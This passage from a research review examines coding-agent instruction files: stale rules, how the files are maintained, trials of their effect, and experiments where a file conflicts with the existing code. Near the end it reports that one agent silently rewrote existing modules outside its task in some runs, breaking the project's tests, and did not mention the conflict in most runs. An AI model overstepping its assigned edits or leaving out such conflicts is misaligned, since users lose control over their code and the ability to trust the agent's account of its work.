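Ghimire and Damian tentatively suggest that many of the broken rules are target rules, goals that the existing code has yet to meet. They rely on a distinction between prescriptive and descriptive architecture that is much older than coding agents. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, wrote that an architectural style can be used descriptively, to record how the parts of a system fit together, or prescriptively, to limit how they can fit together. Later authors apply the two words to whole designs. In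 *A Software Architecture Teacher's Dilemmas* (2021), the prescriptive architecture is the blueprint for building a system, and the descriptive architecture is what architects recover from the finished code. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021), a survey of the research, equates the two with the intended and the implemented architecture, and uses "erosion" mainly for cases where the implemented architecture comes to violate the intended one.

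Apache Airflow's *AGENTS instructions*, written for a program that schedules data-processing jobs, seem to mix the two in a list headed "Architecture Boundaries". One item says that users write their workflows with a particular toolkit, which is simply a description. Another says that workers, the processes that carry out the jobs, "never access the metadata DB directly". That could be a fact about today's code, a ban on future changes or a goal, and all three would be worded the same way. (The statement may well be true. The point is that an agent can't tell from the text what to conclude if it finds a counterexample.)

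The best evidence for reading these rules as targets comes from files that announce a migration. In the project that was "actively removing" Material UI, the imports that broke the rule fell from 132 to 74. Rules about outside libraries were also broken from the start more often than rules between internal parts (24% against 15%), and several of them describe a move away from a library, but with so few rules the gap could be chance. An announced migration doesn't always progress. The legacy folder `pkg/og/` was "being phased out", but the number of imports stayed at 21.

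The other four broken rules in the table don't mention a migration, at least as shortened in the study, and their counts hardly moved. Each could be a target that nobody is working towards, a rule meant only for new code with no plan to change the old, or a mistake by whoever wrote it, believing that the code already complied. The age of the offending imports fits all three explanations.

The study doesn't name the project with the `encoding/json` rule, but nearly the same sentence appears in the *CLAUDE.md* of new-api, a gateway that gives programs a single way to reach many AI providers. Under new-api's rule, developers must convert JSON only through the team's own functions in `common/json.go`, partly so that the team can later switch to a faster library. That reason supports reading the rule as a target, because the switch would be incomplete as long as other code called the old package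 directly. But the file mentions no existing violations and no plan to convert them. The ban also appears in new-api's *AGENTS.md*, a later copy of the file, but without the reason.

The file also lets developers use some of the package's data types, such as `json.RawMessage`. A Go source file has to import `encoding/json` just to refer to that type. If this is the project in the study, some of the 107 imports are probably legitimate, and the rule bans an import that its own exception requires.

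It is also possible that some of these projects did suffer erosion, but before the rule was added to the instruction file. The commit history shows when it was added, but the team may have agreed on the rule years before and let the code slip since. Ghimire and Damian reject another explanation, that developers wrote the rules in reaction to agents' mistakes, because the offending code is mostly older than the file. But the age of the code doesn't seem enough to rule this out. An agent may have copied an old import into new code, and a developer may then have removed the copy and added a rule to prevent the next one. The older imports would still be there, and the history would look the same.

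So reading these rules as targets is well supported where the file announces a migration, but is only a reasonable guess elsewhere. The uncertainty matters because an agent working on such a project is told not to do something that the code already does in dozens of places.

### Writing a rule as a target

Ghimire and Damian recommend that a target rule state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The rule in new-api reads "Do NOT directly import or call encoding/json in business code". Rewritten on their advice, it might look like this:

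```
Target: business code converts JSON only through the functions in
`common/json.go`. All new code must do this.
Allowed: importing `encoding/json` for its types alone, such as
`json.RawMessage`.
Exceptions today: some older files still call the package directly.
To list them, run
`git grep -lE 'json\.(Marshal|Unmarshal)\(' -- '*.go'`.
Do not copy the pattern from them.
Direction: we are removing these calls. If your task changes a
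function that contains one, convert that call and leave the rest
of the file alone.
```

The second entry removes the contradiction about types. The third gives a search command because a list of files, or a count such as "107 imports", would also describe the code and go out of date with the first conversion. The command also finds `common/json.go`, which has to call the package, and misses the package's less common functions, so a team would want to refine it.

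The last entry is invented, since only the team knows whether it plans to convert the old calls. A team with no such plan could write "Leave existing calls as they are" instead. That would change what an agent does when it fixes a bug in one of the older files, and an agent can't tell from the original wording which behavior the team wants. Once the search finds only the wrapper, the team can delete the entries on exceptions and direction and have a linter enforce what is left.

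## How the files are maintained

A team that writes a rule as a target has to return to the file once the old code is gone. Edit histories suggest that many teams won't. Depending on the sample, between a quarter and three quarters of the files have not changed since the commit that created them. Teams edit the others, some of them often, but most edits add lines and few remove any, so a wrong line can survive even in a file that teams edit often.

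### Files that nobody edits

The highest figure comes from a study of 441 private repositories at 27 firms, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which found that developers had committed 73.8% of the AI configuration files once and never modified them. Fewer than half of the repositories had any such file, and the edit histories cover only 196 repositories, from January 2025 to February 2026. The files also include tool settings, saved commands and definitions of specialised agents, which may need fewer changes than a description of the code. Teams that added a file in January 2026 had only weeks to edit it before the record ended.

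The lowest figure comes from very popular projects. In January 2026, for *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) collected the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md of the 100 most-starred applications that had one. Using 14 articles of advice, they listed six "smells" for instruction files, borrowing programmers' term for signs of likely trouble in code. One is "init fossilization", in which an agent drafts the file with the /init command and nobody revises it. They counted every file with a single commit as a case, whether or not an agent had drafted it, and found 24. All 24 projects had later commits to other files, and two had more than 1,500.

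Two other surveys fall in between. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 6,145 agent configuration files, most of them for Claude, and *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) covers 155 AGENTS.md files from the format's first months.

| Files | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI configuration of all kinds in company repositories (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | Never modified | 73.8% |
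| Agent configuration, mostly for Claude (*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*) | One commit | 58.5% |
| Early AGENTS.md files (*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*) | Never changed | 50% |
| Instruction files that agents' pull requests had changed (Shanto and colleagues) | One recorded edit | 40.4% |
| Main instruction files with path claims (Ghimire and Damian) | Never edited after creation | 38% |
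| Files of the 100 most-starred applications (dos Santos and colleagues) | One commit | 24% |

Age explains part of the spread. Half of the 6,145 configuration files were at most four months old, so many had had little time to change. But the pattern remains after adjusting for age. The median configuration file received 0.4 commits a month, against 0.75 for GitHub Actions files (scripts that run a project's tests automatically) of roughly the same age. Popularity probably matters too, since a project with many contributors has more people who might notice an error. The figure from Shanto and colleagues is based on a collection of pull requests that agents submitted, so it leaves out changes that developers committed directly.

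According to the summary in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026), other research describes the files as actively maintained through small edits. This is compatible with the table, because a minority of files receives most of the edits. Of the 760 commits to the 100 popular files, at least 426 (56%) were to the 31 files with 11 to 20 commits each.

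### Who edits, and what prompts them

One person usually maintains each file that does change. In the 448 files that Shanto and colleagues followed, the median number of authors was one, and the most active author made between 88.5% and 96.2% of the edits on average, depending on the type of file. Files with only one recorded edit raise these averages because they can only have one author. Leaving them out would lower the figure for Copilot's instruction files from 88.5% to about 78%, which is still high.

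People other than the author seem to rarely discuss the text. Dos Santos and colleagues looked at the 383 pull requests that had changed their 100 files. People discussed the file in substance in only 17 of them, and discussed a problem with it in only two. However, a reviewer can read a line and approve it without commenting.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 users of code editors with built-in agents, such as Cursor, and 78% named correcting the agent's errors as a main reason for changing the rules in their instruction files. But when the researchers classified 511 rule changes from public projects, they attributed only 32 (6%) to such errors. More than half of the changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or gave background that the agent lacked.

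Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember the frustrating cases best. The survey also counts people who ever edit for this reason, while the repository figure counts individual changes. A rule that someone added after a mistake looks like ordinary background unless the commit message mentions the mistake. The true share is therefore probably above 6%, but nobody knows by how much.

The trigger also seems to vary with the type of file. Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of edits to Copilot's files came within 14 days after an agent's pull request had failed or needed heavy review. For CLAUDE.md, 65.2% of edits came in the same pull request as a code change, while just over half of the edits to AGENTS.md had no obvious trigger. The Copilot figure may be partly coincidence. If agents submit several pull requests a week to a project, almost any edit will come within two weeks after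 a failed pull request.

If visible mistakes prompt many of the edits, a wrong line that causes no visible mistake, such as the stale test command in pyflow, can last a long time. Even when people do edit the file after a mistake, they usually add a rule. In Cai and colleagues' sample, 22 of the 32 corrections did so, and only three deleted a rule. Across all 511 changes, 26 were deletions.

Developers made about a fifth of the changes (96) to keep rules consistent with the code, mostly by rewording existing rules. Rules about folder structure had a change rate of 37%, compared with 7% for rules about security. Most of these projects had only one or two contributors, so the pattern may not hold for larger teams.

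### Files that keep growing

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public repositories. Across 1,776 files, the number of instructions rose by an average of 221% between the first version and the last, while the instructions themselves became only 5% longer. A few files grew enormously and raised the average. The median file gained about 19%, and in 27% of repositories with more than one version, the number of instructions fell.

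Of roughly 125,000 instructions that disappeared, 67% did so in mass rewrites, which are commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions at once. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow for ten commits on each side of a rewrite, the number of instructions grew faster after the rewrite (4.8% per commit) than before it (2.8%).

He also estimated how the chance of an individual deletion changes with age. If *a* numbers the commits to the file after the one that added the instruction, so that the first later commit has *a* = 1, the chance that commit *a* deletes an instruction that is still there is about

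*h*(*a*) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222*a*)

The chance that an instruction is individually deleted, *h*(*a*), is about 6% at the first later commit and halves every 3.1 commits. Multiplying the survival probabilities 1 − *h*(*a*) over all ages gives 0.745, so about three quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually and would stay until someone rewrote the file. If the chance stayed at 6%, every instruction would eventually be deleted.

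Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there. The author knows which failure prompted it, but that knowledge fades, and then nobody can be sure that deleting the rule is safe. Testing each line separately doesn't settle the matter, because two lines may guard against the same failure. Removing either one looks harmless, while removing both brings the failure back. Ruling this out completely would mean testing every combination of lines, and the median file's 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations. (Most lines don't interact, so a partial test would catch a lot, but few teams run even that.)

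Developers delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits this account. Chakrabarti also argues that outdated content can't explain the deletions, because older lines would then be more likely to be deleted, and they are less likely. But Ghimire and Damian found that paths tend to go stale early, so if developers deleted lines as they became wrong, deletions would also be concentrated among young lines. Forgetting may well be part of the cause, but the fall in the deletion rate with age doesn't prove it.

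### Whether a recorded reason makes deletion easier

Chakrabarti proposes that teams write the reason next to each rule, as programmers do with comments in code. The invented online shop's ban on `requests` might carry the note "it blocks the server while waiting for a reply". If the team later changes how the server works, anyone who reads the note can see that the ban may no longer be needed.

Few files give reasons for their instructions. A keyword search found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of the instructions. Zarzycki's census found a reason for 26% of directives, and the gap is probably due to method, since a keyword search misses reasons that are worded differently. A reason can also get lost when someone copies a rule to another file, as happened in new-api.

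Chakrabarti tested the idea on writing tasks with hidden requirements that a program can check, such as the number of sentences. One model wrote the responses, and a second maintained its instructions, adding or deleting them after vague complaints such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". In one condition, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction, and later maintainers could see these comments but the writing model could not. After 51 rounds, instruction lists without comments were 211% longer than the original set, and those with comments were 1.4% longer. Responses met 44% of the requirements in both conditions.

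A shorter version of the experiment, with 15 rounds, included a control in which the maintainer saw comments from unrelated tasks. Lists maintained without comments ended 56% above the smallest adequate set, those with genuine comments 13% above it, and those with unrelated comments 0.2% below it. Shrinking the list therefore didn't require the right reasons. However, the unrelated comments lowered the share of requirements met by 5.1 percentage points, so genuine reasons seem to help mainly with choosing what to delete. Because the requirements stayed fixed throughout, the experiment tested whether comments help to remove surplus rules, but not whether they help to remove outdated ones.

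A test on 11 real instruction files comes closer to practice. A model reconstructed the reasons for the instructions from each project's history, and another model then pruned the files. With the reasons it deleted 17.1% of a file, and without them 6.0%. Two further models judged how well an agent followed the original instructions on 680 combinations of task and instruction:

| Version of the file | Instructions followed |
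|---|---|
| Original, before anyone pruned it | 42.1% |
| After the project's own mass rewrite | 37.5% |
| After pruning without reasons | 37.6% |
| After pruning with reasons | 44.2% |

Recording the reasons for rules made this model more likely to delete them, with no apparent loss. But the gain over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 points, in a single run on 11 files. The effect on people is untested, and recorded reasons can also become outdated. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting rules that matter for safety.

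### Two dated cases

Large and active projects also have stale lines. Xu and Wu describe one at Supabase, which makes an open-source database platform. The company moved its dashboard from version 18 to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For the next 13 days, a skill file for agents still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns.

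In the other case, the makers of Codex CLI, a coding agent, overlooked an instruction in their own repository for agents to update a document that had been deleted. The instruction remained for 24 days after the deletion. It probably did less harm than in the Supabase case, because an agent that looks for a missing document at least finds out that it is missing.

Maintainers later corrected both files, which is partly why Xu and Wu could measure exactly how long the text was outdated, from the code change to the commit that fixed it. Outdated lines that nobody has noticed have no such end date. In Ghimire and Damian's survey, most of the stale paths that outlasted the code change were still in the files when the record ended.

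### What edit counts cannot show

An unedited file may still be correct. A CLAUDE.md that only tells Claude to read AGENTS.md contains almost nothing that could go stale, yet it counts as "never modified" just as a neglected 500-line description does. Longer files can stay correct too. At Ghimire and Damian's rate of about one stale path per 100 claim-months, a file with nine path claims that nobody edits for four months has a 70% chance of containing no stale paths.

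A file that has been edited may also be wrong, as pyflow's AGENTS.md is. A commit shows that someone changed part of the file, but not that they read the rest. Reminders to review the file would therefore be better targeted if they were triggered by code changes rather than by the file's age.

The content of the edits is more informative than their number, but research on it has barely begun. Voria and colleagues plan to sort more than 10,000 commits to instruction files by purpose, separating corrections from additions and adaptations to new circumstances. They will then compare the quality of the code that agents wrote after each kind of edit. They have published the study design but no results.

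## Trials of agents with and without instruction files

How much a neglected file matters depends on how instruction files affect agents. In controlled trials, agents completed about as many tasks without a file as with one. But the file changed how they worked, because they mostly followed its specific instructions, such as which tool to use. Some trials found that a file made the work cheaper, while others found that it made the work more expensive.

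### Whether agents complete more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the broadest trial. They gave four agents real programming tasks and counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed all of the benchmark's tests. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built from reported problems in popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so each agent wrote one with its own setup command. For a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, the researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had added a file. On these tasks they could compare three conditions:

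| Agent and model | No file | File written by the agent | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the agents' own files lowered it by 1.8, but neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.37). On SWE-bench Lite, the agents' files lowered the average by about half a point. The only significant difference in success was between the two kinds of file, with the developers' files about 4 points ahead (*p* = 0.038). The developers' files could still have a modest benefit, since their *p*-value is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about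 6.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on far fewer tasks, 17 from three Python projects, one of which (opshin) is also in CTXBENCH. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri calculates that a trial of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so finding little difference is weak evidence that the files have no effect.

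Khatri's inspection of the failures is more informative. In the attempts that came within a few tests of passing, the agents had usually understood the project but written the wrong code. One task required a program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. A general project guide would not have prevented that. Khatri reran two of these tasks on both agents, with and without the file, and the file never turned a failure into a pass.

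*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit, but it tested general rules and left out project-specific ones, so it did not test descriptions of code. The researchers gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 seven sets of rules, on 58 tasks that it had solved in only some of its earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of the tasks with no rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with them. Rules picked at random did as well as expert ones, and the researchers suggest that any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully. However, the 50.0% may have been an unlucky run. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without rules over three runs, more than it had solved with four of the seven sets.

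All of these trials measure whether an agent's code works, which is only part of what teams want from an instruction file. For example, the invented online shop bans the `requests` library, but a patch that imports it and fixes the bug would pass the tests and count as a success, whether or not the agent had seen the ban.

### Time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that a coding agent worked faster and wrote less when it had an instruction file. They had Codex, running the model gpt-5.2-codex, redo 124 merged pull requests from 10 projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median run took 70.3 seconds instead of 98.6 (29% less), and the median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440 (17% less). Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The median amount of text the model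 read rose by 3%, which was not significant. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct, and they inspected 50 results only to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

Gloaguen and colleagues found, by contrast, that developers' instruction files added 3.3 steps to the average task on CTXBENCH and about 19% to the average cost, while files written by the agents added 3.9 steps and 23%. Agents with a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 also produced 20% more reasoning text with developers' files than without.

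Khatri suggests that the two earlier trials conflict because each happened to use tasks of the right difficulty for a different agent. On 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted in his own data, only one agent had mixed results, solving the task in some attempts and failing in others. This could affect success rates. But he describes the earlier trials as one of Codex and one of Claude, and two of Gloaguen and colleagues' four pairings of agent and model ran in Codex. One of those two used GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues tested, and its cost per CTXBENCH task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' file. The choice of agent is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the trials conflict.

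Other differences seem more promising:

- **Measures.** Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens. The dollar cost in the other trial also depends on how much the model reads, and the file itself adds to that at every step.
- **Tasks.** Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files. CTXBENCH changes averaged 119 lines, and the largest had almost 2,000.
- **Files.** Lulla and colleagues kept only files that covered conventions, project structure and the project's purpose, which left 26 of 89 projects to draw from. Gloaguen and colleagues took whatever file each project had.

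Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Part of the extra cost comes from testing. When Gloaguen and colleagues cut the section on testing from the files that GPT-5.2 had written, the model's cost per CTXBENCH task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, and its success rate hardly changed (68.1% to 66.7%). A team that asks for those tests may still think they are worth the money.

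### Finding the right code

Eight of the 12 developer-written files in CTXBENCH include an overview of the codebase, as do nearly all the files that three of the four models wrote. To test whether instruction files help agents find the right code sooner, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the developers had changed in the real fix. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

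This is probably because the agents could get the same information elsewhere. In a further test, the researchers had each agent write its file, then deleted the project's other documentation, including READMEs and example code. The agents' files now improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This result is only suggestive, because the test left out Claude Code to save money and the gain is about as small as the non-significant one from developers' files. But it fits reports from developers who saw a clear improvement after adding a file, since many small projects have little other documentation.

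A guide may help more if it is revised in response to the model's own mistakes. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and limited it to about 16,000 tokens of text at a time. It solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with an automatically generated guide, and 33.0% after it had repeatedly revised the guide in response to practice bugs it failed to fix. With the refined guide, the model produced many more patches that the benchmark could test, though the share of these that were correct was about 59% in every condition. The researchers attribute the increase in patches to the model reaching the right file more often.

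### Agents follow specific instructions

The files did not improve agents' success, but not because agents ignored them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' trial, agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. These comparisons exaggerate the file's influence if they include projects that don't use the tool at all. But agents also used such tools more on the same tasks with a file than without one.

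Khatri found a similar change in opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. He noticed this only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex's running times did not change. Agents may also comply less as sessions grow longer, as they did in research cited by Cai and colleagues.

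None of these trials checked whether the files were correct. Gloaguen et al. and Lulla et al. used the developers' file as it stood just before the change, including any errors. Khatri rated his three files for coverage and specificity but not accuracy. If only about 2% of the paths in such files are wrong, few tasks would have involved an error, so the averages mostly reflect the effect of correct lines. Agents that use uv because a file mentions it may well keep trying to use it after the team has switched to another tool, but testing this would require experiments with deliberately wrong files.

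### The advice to write less

In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from the first two trials. He advises developers to delete every line that an agent could work out by reading the code, and not to let agents draft the file. He argues that such lines cost money in every session and go out of date. He adds that Gloaguen and colleagues tested fresh files, so older ones should do worse. The files that agents wrote for the trial were fresh, but the developers' files could have been any age.

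Tool makers now give similar advice. Anthropic's *best practices* recommends cutting any line unless Claude would make mistakes without it. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) warns that a full directory listing "becomes stale quickly and duplicates information the model can retrieve in seconds". Kearns's *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the format, recommends keeping an instruction only if it changes what the agent does. The guidance is not entirely consistent, since Anthropic still suggests starting with a draft from /init, and its *Using CLAUDE.md files* presents the file as a way to make sure Claude always knows the project's structure.

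The argument from staleness is the stronger of the two, because a path left out of the file can't become wrong. The invented shop's file could omit the line "Database queries live in `shop/storage/`", since an agent can find the queries with one search.

The argument from cost is weaker, at least for overviews. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed only the overview from GPT-5.2's files, the cost fell by 15% on CTXBENCH and 8% on SWE-bench Lite, but neither drop was significant. Success on CTXBENCH fell from 68.1% to 62.3% (*p* = 0.15), which could easily be chance but doesn't support the idea that overviews are useless.

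Advice about the length of instruction files has even less evidence to support it. Anthropic warns that Claude ignores instructions in bloated files, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between a file's length and the success rate. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* noted in May 2026 that no controlled comparison had validated the usual recommendations on length and placement.

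### What an agent cannot read off the code

The main reply to the advice is that code shows what a team did, which may not be what it wants next. Suppose the shop has converted some of its files from `requests` to `httpx`. An agent can find both libraries in seconds, but nothing in the code shows which one the team is abandoning. If most files still use `requests`, an agent that follows the majority will choose wrongly. The Go project with 107 imports of `encoding/json` is a real example. Microsoft recommends writing down these "choices the codebase cannot settle consistently", along with facts about intent, such as that an old-looking folder is still in use.

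Unusual commands are another example. The AGENTS.md for Kubo, a Go program, specifies `make build` because the standard `go build` omits settings the program needs. Kearns points out that an experienced Go developer could make a reasonable choice here and still get it wrong. An agent could find the settings in the project's build script, but it has little reason to look there if the standard command appears to work. Likewise, an agent can discover that opshin's tests are slow by running them, but that takes 20 minutes.

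Osmani accepts much of this. His examples of lines worth keeping include one about using uv and a warning not to delete a deprecated folder that production code still imports. The disagreement is over what counts as discoverable. An agent could find those imports by searching, so a strict reading of his rule would remove the warning. It seems more sensible to ask whether an agent is likely to look before it acts, and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

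A shorter file can still go stale. The warning about the deprecated folder becomes false once the last import is gone, and a preference for `httpx` becomes false if the team changes its mind. Cutting the lines an agent could discover for itself removes many of the path claims that a program could check, so a larger share of the remaining statements are ones only the team can confirm. Kearns thinks an old warning about a folder that has moved is worse than no warning. Anthropic makes the same judgement about outdated instructions in general in a help page, which recommends a quarterly review to delete them. Neither cites a trial comparing outdated instructions with none.

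Instruction files can point to some facts instead of copying them. Microsoft suggests naming the file that holds the supported software versions, so that each number appears in only one place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that recommends maintaining instruction files like configuration, describes a README from its author's own work that gave three inconsistent counts of the same skill library. At Supabase, a line that sent agents to the dashboard's dependency list would have stayed correct when the team moved from React 18 to React 19, but the separate instruction to avoid React 19 patterns would still have needed an edit.

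## Experiments in which the file and the code disagree about a convention

When an instruction file and the existing code use different conventions, coding agents nearly always follow the file. In the largest experiment, they did so in 90% of their choices, and one of the two agents tested almost always pointed out the disagreement. Adding a single sentence to the user's own instruction file made both agents follow the code instead. Such a sentence helps when the file is out of date, but it would probably do harm when the file describes a convention that the code is meant to adopt but hasn't yet.

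### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) came across the effect in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, a study of which facts an agent needs in view when it edits code. To see what happens when two sources disagree about a fact, they built a small project whose existing modules contradicted its written standard, STYLE.md. The standard's ten rules covered matters such as how to round money, name functions, format log messages and read a field that may be missing from the input. The agent had to write a series of new functions, and a script released each task only after the agent had finished the one before. Each task needed different arithmetic, so the agent could not solve them all with one template.

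The existing code contradicted four of the standard's ten rules in some trials and all ten in others. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where it conflicted with the code. The result held for three models in one harness and also in a second harness, and the agents were as consistent on the last task as on the first. No agent edited the standard or the old code to remove the contradiction.

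STYLE.md described good practice, so the agents may have been simply writing good code rather than following the file. The researchers therefore reversed the roles, so that the standard required the worse practice and the existing code showed the better one. The clearest example is how the code stored amounts of money. Computers can't store most decimal fractions exactly as floating-point numbers, so in Python `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, and such errors can make totals wrong. Careful programs store amounts as whole numbers of cents, as the existing code did. The standard required floating-point numbers, and the agents used them.

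Mohammadi and colleagues then compared a wrong standard with a correct one and with none at all. They ran ten trials of twelve tasks in each condition and counted how often the agents chose the better form:

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Only the code | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

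They conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That is true if all its rules are wrong, but most real files contain both correct and wrong rules. On these figures, a correct rule raises the share of good decisions from 33% to 100%, while a wrong rule lowers it to 0%. The share of good decisions with the file should therefore equal the share of its rules that are correct, so keeping the file is better if that share is more than a third. This assumes that agents treat each rule separately, which they seem to have done when the code contradicted only four of the ten. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is doubtful when one of them concerns money. Deleting only the wrong rules would be better still, but someone would have to find them first.

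Without a standard, agents chose the better form only 33% of the time, even though the existing code demonstrated it, so agents without a rule evidently don't just copy the code around them.

The researchers say they added the conflict trials later. None of the four predictions they had specified in advance covered two sources that disagree. Chance or selective analysis is unlikely to explain a result this one-sided. But the 3,385 decisions in the table come from only 30 trials on a single invented project, so they are far from independent. The 95% interval for the share of the 39 conflict trials in which agents follow the standard is 91% to 100%.

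### Forty projects and sixteen conventions

Xu and Wu, who credit Mohammadi and colleagues with first showing the effect, tested it on more projects and with newer models. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a set of passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In each project the code used one convention throughout and the file required another. For example, the file might tell agents to report messages with `print()` while every module used Python's logging library.

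Each feature involved four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds of convention, including how to store money and how to signal an error to the calling code. Every kind appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file called for `print()` and the code used logging, while others had the reverse, so a model's own preference for logging could not produce the result. The feature requests described what the program should do without mentioning conventions.

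The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project twice with an extra sentence in the user-level file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. When a project's documentation and code disagreed, the sentence required the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply. A script classified the agents' choices. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each reply mentioned a conflict, without knowing which condition the reply came from.

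| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

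In the 79 runs where Claude Code reported the conflict between the file and the code, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. In one reply it listed four existing modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md". It had read the code correctly, but it treated the code, not the file, as wrong.

In 60 of 80 runs, Codex CLI followed the file without mentioning any conflict. In the other 20, it also rewrote existing modules to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project it replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings. The project's original tests import `Column`, so they could no longer run. The researchers restored the original tests after every run, and these tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites.

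All the other runs passed, including all 80 in which Claude Code worked without the sentence. The tests therefore did not detect new code that used the wrong convention. The wrong convention may be harmless in log messages, but some conventions affect how parts of a program work together. For example, the invented online shop's file has the line "Return `None` when a lookup finds nothing". Suppose the team has since changed its lookups to raise an error. An agent that follows the file will write a lookup that returns `None`, and code that relies on an error to stop it will continue with a missing value. A test of the new lookup alone could easily pass.

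Claude Code did not follow the file equally on every subject. When the convention concerned money or configuration, most of its choices did not match the file. The conventions in the file and the code were swapped in some projects, so a model that ignored both and always stored money the same way would match the file about half the time. Claude Code may therefore have relied partly on its own defaults, the code, or both. By contrast, the agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' trials tended to follow the file on money. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two experiments used different models and projects.

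A figure of 90.1% is high even for instructions that nothing contradicts. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over project files, system prompts and other places. The models followed 72% to 86% of the rules, and only 66% to 79% of those that went against their default behavior. The comparison is loose because the rules were more varied and a language model judged most of the results. Still, it suggests that contradictory code did little to discourage the agents in Xu and Wu's projects from following the instructions. A third condition, with a file that agreed with the code, would have shown how much difference the contradiction made.

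### Whether rank explains the result

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, in which the file ranks as an instruction and the code only as tool output. If this is right, agents should follow a stale file even after they notice the conflict, and telling them that the code takes precedence should reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. The experiment also showed that Claude Code's emphatic preamble isn't necessary for the effect, since Codex CLI followed the file even more often without one.

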